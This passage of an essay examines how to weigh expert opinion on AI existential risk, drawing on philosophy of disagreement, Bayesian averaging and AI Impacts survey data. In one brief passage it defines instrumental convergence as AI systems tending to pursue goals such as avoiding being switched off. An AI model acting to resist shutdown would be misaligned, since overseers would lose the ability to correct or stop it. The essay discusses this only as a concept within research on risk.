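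One commenter offered AI risk as a counterexample. He found many of the arguments he had heard from AI researchers very weak, and thought he should stop counting them as peers on this question because they disagreed with him. Lewis replied that following experts probably works better than following non-experts, and asked why someone should trust his own grasp of the arguments over theirs. A crank who thinks he has refuted a theorem can use the same reasoning to conclude that mathematicians are fools.

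In the same discussion, Lewis said that the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong, had "one big win" on AI and little else. Somebody who followed his rule strictly in 2010 would have missed that win but also avoided the community's mistakes. Lewis did not think a single case was much evidence either way, since neither modest nor immodest people should expect to be right every time.

Lewis also discussed the objection that his rule is self-defeating. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject modesty this strong, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He admitted that his answers were incomplete. One was that many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves. Another was that his opponents mostly seemed to claim that people have a right to stand firm, rather than that doing so makes them more accurate. A reader deciding about AI risk wants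 to be accurate.

### When an argument screens off its author

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* emphasizes arguments over reputation. In its first scenario, Arthur hears two equally surprising claims about rocks, neither with a supporting argument. He assigns 90% probability to the one from a famous geologist and 10% to the one from a teenage delinquent. In the second, David supports a surprising claim about physics with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie supports his with an unconvincing argument. Because Arthur can now evaluate the arguments, the speakers' reputations should matter much less.

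One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. Suppose that the truth of a claim affects expert opinion only through the quality of the arguments. Then for someone who knows exactly how good the arguments are:

P(claim is true | arguments and expert opinion) = P(claim is true | arguments)

A reader who finds the case for AI risk strong could ignore the specialists if he knew how good the arguments actually were, but he knows only how good they seem to him. Yudkowsky acknowledged that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely, partly because good authorities are more likely to know of evidence on the other side.

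Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether an argument is sound. He finds 80% of sound arguments strong, but also 40% of unsound ones, so finding this one strong has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises his probability to 67%. He then learns that most specialists reject it. If the majority rejects 20% of sound arguments of this kind and 80% of unsound ones, its rejection has a ratio of 1/4 and lowers his probability to 33%. A much better judge, who also finds 80% of sound arguments strong but only 2% of unsound ones, would start with a ratio of 40 and still be at 91% after hearing the specialists.

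So the worse a reader is at judging arguments, the more the specialists' opinion should move him. The figures assume that his mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Their opinion should move him less if they have not examined the argument. If Karnofsky was right that they mostly had not, their rejection has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and even the weaker judge can stay near 67%.

### The case against modesty in Inadequate Equilibria

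Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The title refers to situations in which an institution keeps failing because nobody able to fix it would gain by doing so. In one of the book's main examples, Yudkowsky concludes from reading economics bloggers that the Bank of Japan is making mistakes that cost trillions of dollars. He reports that the bank later changed its leadership and its policy, and that real growth of 2.3% followed. Lewis thought this was a weak example because Yudkowsky had got the argument from a recognised authority, and choosing between experts requires less confidence in one's own judgment than overruling all of them.

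In his replies to comments, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to two claims. The first is that groups of apparent experts are reasonably often so badly organised for finding the truth that a sensible outsider can do better. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell when this has happened.

It is fairly plausible that AI research was such a case in 2010, since researchers had a professional interest in believing their work was safe. But they would have had that interest whether or not the danger was real, so it makes their lack of concern weaker evidence of safety but does not show that they were wrong.

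Carl Shulman, also commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions fail. He also described a more careful way to disagree with experts, which is to find out whether they claim to have reasons an outsider hasn't seen. He said that physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics don't claim to have further, obscure arguments, so an outsider can read what each side says. The same check would be useful for AI risk. If a researcher answers the published arguments point by point, readers can assess her answers. If she says that years of building these systems have taught her how they behave, readers have more reason to defer, because they can't check her experience.

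### Equal weight and the Independence principle

Philosophers have argued about simpler cases in which two people have the same evidence and, as far as either can tell, the same ability. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and start out thinking they are equally good at it. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she would think she had been right in about 70 of them and conclude that she was the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that she could reach this conclusion without ever learning which horses had won.

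The equal weight view sometimes allows a person to keep her own answer rather than move halfway towards someone else's. Elga says that a person's confidence that she is right should equal what she would have expected before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one says $28 while the other says $280, the first can keep her answer. Before doing the sum, she would have expected a friend who gave such an absurd answer to be the one who was wrong.

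Readers can apply the same test to AI risk by asking what chance they would have given themselves, before studying the arguments, of being right in a disagreement with most specialists. For someone who has never trained a machine-learning system, the answer is probably well below 50%.

The reader may still have a reason not to adopt the balance of informed opinion. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion in the first place. Similarly, a reader who disagrees with the specialists about AI risk may also disagree with them about how soon AGI will arrive, whether great intelligence brings kindness and how far to trust speculative arguments. If he thinks they are wrong about all of this, Elga's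 view does not require him to count them as peers.

But the specialists can treat him the same way. Two communities could both follow Elga's view and never move closer together. Lewis tries to prevent this by telling people not to rate someone's judgment lower just because they disagree, since that leads everyone to dismiss whoever disagrees with them.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which says that someone assessing an opponent's opinion of a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind her own initial opinion of that claim. (This is different from the independence of opinions, which concerns shared sources.) His example is another restaurant bill, where two friends with equally good records calculate each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither can reasonably dismiss the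 other's answer as a mistake just because it differs from her own.

Independence allows a reader to discount a specialist because she has never read the arguments, misdescribes them or owns shares in an AI company, but not on the grounds that AGI is dangerous and she has failed to see it. Karnofsky's claim that no academic field covers AI risk is also a permitted reason, since someone who thinks the danger is small could accept it.

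### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly's position gives more support to a reader who wants to keep her view despite disagreement. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* he argues that a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself tend to make a person's belief unreasonable once that person has examined the evidence thoroughly. He later defended a total evidence view, on which what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people think of it.

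Christensen discusses two cases that Kelly used against the equal weight view. In the first, the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person, Right, says 20%, and a peer, Wrong, says 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, but Kelly thinks it implausible that Right has to move as far as Wrong. In the second, the evidence again supports 20%, but Wrong says 70% and Wronger says 90%. They compromise on 80%, and Kelly doubts that meeting halfway can make 80% reasonable when both have misjudged the evidence.

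Christensen agrees that 80% is not a reasonable belief. He answers that conciliation only covers how people should respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. They can respond properly to that and still be unreasonable because they misread the rest of the evidence.

The total evidence view gives the reader little help in deciding what to do. If the arguments for AI risk support 50%, he may stay fairly close to it, but if they support only 10%, he should never have been at 50%. To find out which figure they support, he would have to settle the question on which he and the specialists disagree. Still, the example of Wrong and Wronger is a useful warning to any close community that works out its view of AI risk mainly by comparing its members' opinions, because their agreement is only as good as their reading of the evidence.

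### Averaging 10% and 50%

A reader who decides to combine his estimate with the specialist's still has to choose a method. In his reply to Finney, Hanson asked whether a majoritarian should take a linear or a geometric average.

The ordinary (linear) average of 10% and 50% is 30%. To find the geometric average of the odds, the reader converts the estimates to odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, multiplies 1/9 by 1 and takes the square root, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Someone who knows that the two people had separate evidence and started from the same odds can instead use Bayes' rule, as in the example for Aumann's theorem, by multiplying their current odds and dividing by their shared starting odds.

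| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 30% |
| Geometric average of the odds | 25% |
| Bayes' rule, both started at 50% | 10% |
| Bayes' rule, both started at 20% | 31% |
| Bayes' rule, both started at 1% | 92% |

The last row is correct, though it looks strange. If two people both started at 1%, and one rose to 10% and the other to 50%, each has found evidence of danger, and their combined evidence is very strong. The 10% row matches the result of Upco, a rule recommended by one of Lewis's commenters, which multiplies the odds and so treats the reader's 50% as no evidence.

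Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, criticises averaging because it ignores how people reached their figures. If everyone gives the same figure, the average is that figure, even when they reached it from separate evidence and their agreement should make them more confident. He gives the example of three equally successful gamblers, two of whom judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the third uses a mathematical system. Each of the first two learns less from agreeing with the other than from agreeing with the third.

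People arguing about AI risk mostly work from the same published arguments, so multiplying their odds would usually count those arguments several times. An average is safer, and the reader can weight it. If the reader's estimate is 50% and a specialist's is 10%, the ordinary average is 30%, but it falls to 20% if he gives the specialist three times his own weight. If there are nine specialists at 10% and all ten people are weighted equally, the average is 14%.

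The choice between the two averages matters most when someone gives an extreme estimate. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric average of the odds is about 2%. The ordinary average makes sense if readers think one of the ten is right and have no idea which. The geometric average makes more sense if they think all ten are estimating roughly from the same evidence, with errors that multiply or divide the odds.

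### Which experts to follow

None of these methods specifies whose opinions to include. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, discussed this problem in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). He thought the long-term effects of AGI would most likely be extremely bad, and he wanted to know whether the experts disagreed.

Judging by the survey that Dreyfus had refused to join, Muehlhauser was somewhat more pessimistic than the most-cited AI researchers. But it seemed to him that these researchers knew a great deal about current methods and had usually not thought much about long-term effects. He then considered "AGI impact experts", a group with no standard credential. The most likely candidates, including himself, knew the arguments well but had no special record of accurate predictions. He believed he was unusually pessimistic even among the people who seemed to him to have thought long and carefully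 about AGI, but he couldn't be sure because nobody had surveyed them.

He compared the situation to belief in God. Specialists in the arguments for God's existence are mostly theists, but nearly all of them were theists before they studied the arguments. Philosophers and physicists in general are mostly atheists. One commenter used the same comparison to argue against him, saying that people who don't expect dangerous AI are unlikely to spend a career studying it, so he should not set aside the views of the wider community of AI researchers. Another replied that the comparison fails because children are not raised to fear AI. That is a fair difference, but people who already worry about AI can still choose to study it.

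Muehlhauser also considered asking what a broad group of generally trustworthy people would think if they had his evidence, an idea he adapted from Nick Beckstead. This avoids choosing a specialist field, but it requires guessing what those people would think, and a worried person will probably guess that they would be worried too. Muehlhauser said that in practice he stayed very uncertain about whether his view was contrarian when he could find no obvious and reasonably trustworthy group of experts.

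Lewis and Habryka (2018) discussed the same difficulty publicly. Oliver Habryka, who was working on LessWrong's new site, agreed with much of modesty in principle but expected most people to apply it badly. They would have trouble deciding who counts as an expert and would not notice when they had become the best-informed person. And if everyone listened mainly to each other, they could start an information cascade, in which people copy a mistaken opinion because many others seem to hold it.

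Lewis conceded that people can "gerrymander" the expert class to get the answer they wanted. This is easy on AI risk, where a worried reader can count safety researchers as the experts and an unworried one can count AI researchers in general. Lewis still thought that deferring to experts was usually better than relying on one's own judgment. He judged expertise by accuracy, not status, so he would follow superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) over intelligence analysts wherever the superforecasters had the better record.

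Habryka and Lewis disagreed about how far general reasoning skill carries over to technical subjects. On whether cold fusion is possible, Habryka would be torn between trusting a good physicist and trusting a superforecaster, and might favor the superforecaster if the superforecaster had a week to work on the question. Lewis put more weight on detailed knowledge of the field. Two people who are both modest about their own judgment can therefore defer to different groups on AI risk, giving more weight to forecasters if they agree with Habryka or to specialists if they agree with Lewis.

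Non-specialists who try to choose between groups of experts also have reason to doubt their choice. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Knowing Our Limits* that amateurs can fairly easily find evidence that they are bad at telling which side in an expert dispute is more reliable. He concludes that amateurs should be less confident unless they have some special reason to trust the experts who agree with them.

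### What would move Englander

Aryeh Englander, who was writing a PhD on how likely these risks are, took modesty almost to its limit. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, he put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance of a permanent catastrophe, if such AI arrives, between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall chance of catastrophe between 0.005% and about 90%. He distrusted his own reading of the arguments because it changed with whatever he had read last, and because many people at least as clever as him, who knew more and had thought about it for longer, disagreed with him.

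He then listed six things that would change his mind:

- the opinion of someone with clear expertise who has carefully considered the other side, especially if it differs from the opinions of that person's close associates;
- good reasons to trust one group of experts over another on a particular question;
- signs that experts on one side concede important points to the other;
- evidence that he has misread the experts on any of these matters;
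- a direct argument about AI, if it comes with an explanation of why the experts who disagree have not properly considered it;
- evidence that he has misunderstood what the dispute is about.

Englander said he had learned a lot from concessions. He thought many sceptics accepted much of what people who worry about AI were saying, and this was a large part of why the upper ends of his ranges were so high. Bayes' rule suggests why concessions can be strong evidence. If a sceptic would admit an awkward point 60% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, her admission has a likelihood ratio of 12. If a committed supporter would assert the same point 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, his assertion has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. But a sceptic can admit that AGI could be dangerous without admitting that disaster is likely, as Goertzel's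 position in 2010 showed.

A listener who accepts a direct argument only if it explains why the experts have missed something is applying a very strict condition. He will be slow to learn about a real danger that they have overlooked. But if his opinion tends to change with what he reads, the condition also protects him from being won over by every clever essay.

### Reporting impressions and beliefs separately

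If many people follow Lewis's advice, they can easily mislead each other. Suppose Beatrice averages her 40% with Adam's 80% and tells everyone her estimate is 60%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, and gets 60%. He should have got 53%, the average of 80%, 40% and 40%, but he counted Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice.

Deferring to others can badly distort the balance of opinion when many people defer to the same prominent person. Suppose a well-known writer puts the risk from AI at 50%. Ten readers would each have said 10%, but they average their own figures with his and report 30%. The eleven published figures then average about 32%, while the eleven original opinions average about 14%.

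People can avoid this by reporting two figures, usually called their impression and their belief. A person's impression is what she thinks after examining the evidence herself, and her belief is what she thinks after also taking other people's opinions into account. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, noted that there was no good name for the opinion a person would hold if she did not defer to others. He thought this opinion was arguably the more helpful one to know, even for majoritarians. Lewis agreed that people should usually publish their impressions, and saw their beliefs as mostly for private use.

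Claire Zabel, who replied to *In defence of epistemic modesty*, preferred people to state both their own impression and the belief they reach after deferring to others. She worried that calls for modesty would push them to publish only the belief, which is the worst figure for others to average. Another commenter described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining the average of earlier guesses with their own observation. The more they deferred, the more slowly the group approached the true weight. Individual guesses, however, were generally most accurate when people weighted the average at about 78%. The commenter said these results depended on the model's assumptions. The conflict between individual and group accuracy disappears, however, if people announce their own observations and use the average only privately.

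It is harder to report your own view separately from other people's when the subject is AI risk than when it is a cow's weight. Someone who has worked for years among worried colleagues may not know what she would have thought without them. Another commenter pointed out that people also reveal their beliefs through actions, such as charitable donations. If a donor gives to AI safety mainly because people he respects do so, observers may count the gift as another independent opinion.

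The reader who started at 50% could still say, "My impression is 50%, but given what specialists think, I believe about 20%." Anyone averaging opinions should then use his 50%, and anyone who wants to know how he would bet should use the 20%.

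## Surveys of AI researchers and what a majority shows

In 2010, LessWrong users tried to gauge expert opinion on AI risk by exchanging the names of famous people. In 2014, Muehlhauser could not tell how unusual his pessimism was because nobody had surveyed the group he had in mind. Researchers have since polled thousands of their colleagues. These polls are much better evidence than lists of names, but people on both sides of the debate have drawn conclusions from them that the answers don't support.

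### The 2016 quarrel in MIT Technology Review

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom had relied on surveys of AI researchers, and he offered one of his own. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity."

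AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of its own, gives the details of the poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long and distinguished records in the field, a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

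Of the 80 answers, 74 put superintelligence either more than 25 years away (54), which Etzioni treated as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", or at "never" (20). The 20 who answered "never" had ruled out a threat from superintelligence. The other 60 expected it to arrive, but Etzioni had asked them only when it would arrive, not what would happen then. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who considered the danger serious, was one of the 54.

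Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They then cited an older survey, which Dreyfus had refused to join. In it, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers to assume that human-level machine intelligence would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". More than half of those who replied gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%.

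Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. A larger problem is that Dafoe and Russell added together the probabilities of the two bad outcomes. A researcher who gave 14% to "on balance bad" and 1% to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe) would count towards their majority, despite hardly fearing a catastrophe. On average, the 29 gave 13% to "on balance bad", 8% to "extremely bad" and 60% to the two good outcomes. These figures are enough to refute the idea that leading researchers saw no danger, but they don't show that most of them were worried about existential risk.

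The two polls did not conflict. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also put an even chance of merely human-level AI more than 25 years away. FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reported that a longer analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the results similar. Neither Dafoe, a research associate at FHI, nor Etzioni, the head of an AI institute, was a neutral party. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that claims about risk should be judged on data and that his article had offered unique data. It had, but the data addressed a question other than risk.

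### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for the first two surveys, and from six conferences and journals for the last two. In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

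| Year of the survey | Researchers in the analysis | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

(The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.)

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The mean answer was 18.3%, far above the median of 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account, gives the same mean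 and median to the nearest per cent.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean, which was 16.2% in 2023 according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), moved much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their answers. AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in three versions of the question, and across all three in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been back below 10%.

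A reader who wants to adopt the researchers' overall view has to choose between the median, 10%, and the mean, 18%. The few very worried researchers have more influence on the mean, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme their estimates are.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, reports less worry about the worst case in a 2019 survey. The median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" for humanity and a 2% chance to one as bad as extinction. Eleven per cent were certain that the outcome would be good.

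### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked a random subset of the researchers it surveyed only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate of the probability was 10%, while the median for the main question, which covered any catastrophe AI might cause, was 5%. The narrower question should not have the higher median, because the main question includes every catastrophe it covers. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that the researchers did not have settled estimates. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

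Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything vary even more. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap. In the 2024 round, the gap was still 56 years. Respondents also put the every-task milestone 34 years away when AI Impacts asked how likely it was by given years, but only 17 years away when it asked in what year the milestone would reach given probabilities.

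Analysts can shift the result further using the same survey answers. A reanalysis in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations using the median instead of the mean, which moves the even-chance date to 2073.

The definition of a catastrophe matters as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing special is done about them. In this survey, a catastrophe could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a big cyberattack might cause and humanity would survive. The result is therefore less alarming than it first looks next to the AI Impacts figures.

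Researchers can also think a catastrophe fairly likely and still mention other worries first. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. A researcher who named a different concern could still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

Many AI researchers think the risk is more than negligible, although the surveys don't measure precisely how likely they think it is. In every version of the 2023 question, the median answer was at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers answered 10% or more.

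### Who answered

Nine out of ten researchers did not reply in 2024. If those worried about AI were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. After headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round's framing of questions and the project's background.

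Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to criticism about who took part in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have been safety researchers. Women and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond. The second group was more worried than average, so its underrepresentation would make the results understate researchers' concern.

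Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more made up 51% of respondents in 2024. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would be about 34% of all the researchers invited, which is still a large minority but not a majority.

A self-selected group can give very different answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question as the 2023 survey before the event, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress.

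Grace's strongest reply is that the people who said they had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as the whole sample, 5%, so enthusiasts had not pushed the overall figure up. But the lowest option on that scale was "I can't remember thinking about this", and a person who picks it and then writes "5%" is not reporting the result of an investigation. He may mean that he would not rule the outcome out. So Karnofsky's doubt about researchers who have never examined the claim applies to much of the sample on the main question.

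The latest round was also 21 months old when it was published. A newer poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, is much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But "somewhat plausible" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%, and the sample was a small group of volunteers.

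### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

A survey of people who build AI is useful mainly if they know more than others about its long-run effects. Grace and colleagues think these researchers are well placed to make educated guesses, since they know the technology and have watched it develop. The researchers can also tell which technical obstacles are serious. An economist who wants to know whether developers can reliably control what a system learns to pursue will have to ask machine-learning researchers or read their work.

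But Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape the result. A catastrophe would depend on how fast companies deploy AI, how much power they give it and how governments react, and training neural networks doesn't teach researchers about these things. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is another reason for doubt, since people who understand the subject well should not change their forecasts by decades when a question is rephrased.

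Dafoe and Russell mention a famous mistake by Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time. On 11 September 1933 he called the idea of getting energy out of atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to rely on one eminent expert, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have done better, because Szilard was a physicist too.

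Readers can learn more from AI researchers' views by considering separate questions about AI risk. A majority view among machine-learning researchers is good evidence about whether current training methods give developers firm control over a system's goals. On the chance of human extinction, these researchers have a smaller advantage over other thoughtful people, and panels of forecasters with proven records may have an advantage of their own.

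Even within AI, it is hard to say who knows most. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at the leading companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They can see systems that nobody outside has used, but they also chose to work there, and many stand to gain if AI becomes enormously powerful. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few of them, because the surveys draw names from conferences where these companies now publish less.

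Severin Field, the first author of those interviews, had already surveyed 111 AI experts on how much they knew about the case for concern. In that 2025 survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts.

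This fits the complaint that sceptics have not done the reading, but it would also be true if people who were already worried then read about AI safety and picked up its vocabulary. A term like "instrumental convergence" comes from one side of the dispute, and someone may have thought hard about the danger without encountering it. The sample was also small and may have over-represented people interested in safety. To test whether familiarity causes concern, researchers would have to explain the concepts to a random half of an unconcerned group and see whether that half became more concerned than the other.

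### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that the right experts have answered and that most of them agree. How much does the size of the group add? The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic answer in 1785. An odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

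where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is above 50%, this probability rises with n and approaches certainty. One judge who is right 60% of the time is not much use. With 11 such judges the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each of 101 independent judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Nobody can check whether AI researchers are right more or less than half the time about an event that has never happened.

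Also, the theorem is about votes, while AI Impacts asked for probabilities. A researcher who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance would vote "no" if she had to say whether it will happen. If 101 researchers like her voted, a reader who started at even odds and applied the theorem would put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, although every voter puts it at 10%.

In Etzioni's poll, 60 Fellows expected superintelligence at some point and 20 didn't, so their answers can be treated as yes-or-no votes. If each Fellow was right 60% of the time, one vote has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. The 20 votes against cancel 20 of those in favour, which leaves 40, and 1.5 multiplied by itself 40 times is about 11 million. Hardly anyone would be that certain that superintelligence will arrive on the basis of 80 responses. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the Fellows formed their opinions independently.

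### Why 1,500 researchers may be worth five

If the typical correlation between two people's errors is r, then averaging n opinions reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 opinions with a correlation r of 0.2, the effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. It cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 5. At the same correlation, ten opinions count as about 3.6 independent ones, and those of the 1,489 researchers who answered the extinction questions in 2024 count as about 4.99.

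A large sample still shows more exactly what AI researchers think, though not whether they are right. Grace and colleagues note that the band of uncertainty around their average forecast of when AI will outperform people was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because they had asked more people. Respondents disagreed with each other as widely as before.

Adding people who make different mistakes adds more evidence than adding people of the same kind. Suppose that five AI researchers and five economists are all equally accurate, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each profession and zero between the two. Their ten opinions are worth 5.6 independent ones, more than the opinions of all 1,489 AI researchers are worth. This is a best case, because real economists would share some of the researchers' sources.

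Nobody can measure how correlated AI researchers' errors about catastrophe are while the true answer is unknown, but their forecasts about timing suggest that the correlation is not small. Between the surveys of 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. If the later forecast is closer to the truth, the average researcher had been making much the same mistake as his colleagues for years, though the change may well have been a sensible response to new evidence.

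### When another believer adds nothing

Correlation describes how errors behave in the mass. Philosophers have also asked when one more person's agreement is evidence at all. In *Experts*, Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their ratio can be written as

P(follower agrees | guru asserts the claim, and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru asserts the claim, and it is false)

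Devoted followers agree with their guru whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own word. The independence Goldman asks for can be partial. Additional believers count as evidence if they are less likely to agree with the first expert when he is wrong than when he is right.

Even a poor check can be useful evidence if many people make it independently. Suppose each colleague of an expert agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. One colleague's agreement is then about 1.4 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. If ten colleagues check her work independently, their unanimous agreement is about 21 times as likely if she is right. But if all ten rely on the same check, their agreement is still only about 1.4 times as likely.

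David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that even a follower who believes whatever an expert says may have chosen that expert well. Somebody who cannot judge a claim may be good at recognising people who can. If so, his choice of expert gives a novice some evidence about that expert. This is a fair point, but it depends on the follower having had a real choice. A doctoral student who adopts her supervisor's opinion of AI risk has usually picked the supervisor for other reasons.

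Jennifer Lackey went further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), arguing that people who take a belief from someone else often remain responsible for it. They notice if it clashes with other things they know, check whether the source deserves trust, and can defend the belief when challenged. She thinks experts who depend on each other in this way still count separately, while someone who would repeat anything hardly qualifies as an expert.

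Goldman could accept much of this, since a follower who would notice some mistakes has a ratio above 1 by his own test. The objections mainly show that perfect followers are rare. They don't show how large the ratio usually is, and for a claim that nobody can yet test, it may be only slightly above 1.

Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) focuses on whether two people's agreement was foreseeable rather than on who influenced whom. If a reader could have predicted with certainty that both would reach the same conclusion, the second person's opinion adds no evidence to the first's, whether or not they ever met. Two strangers with the same training and evidence might be as predictable as a guru and his disciple.

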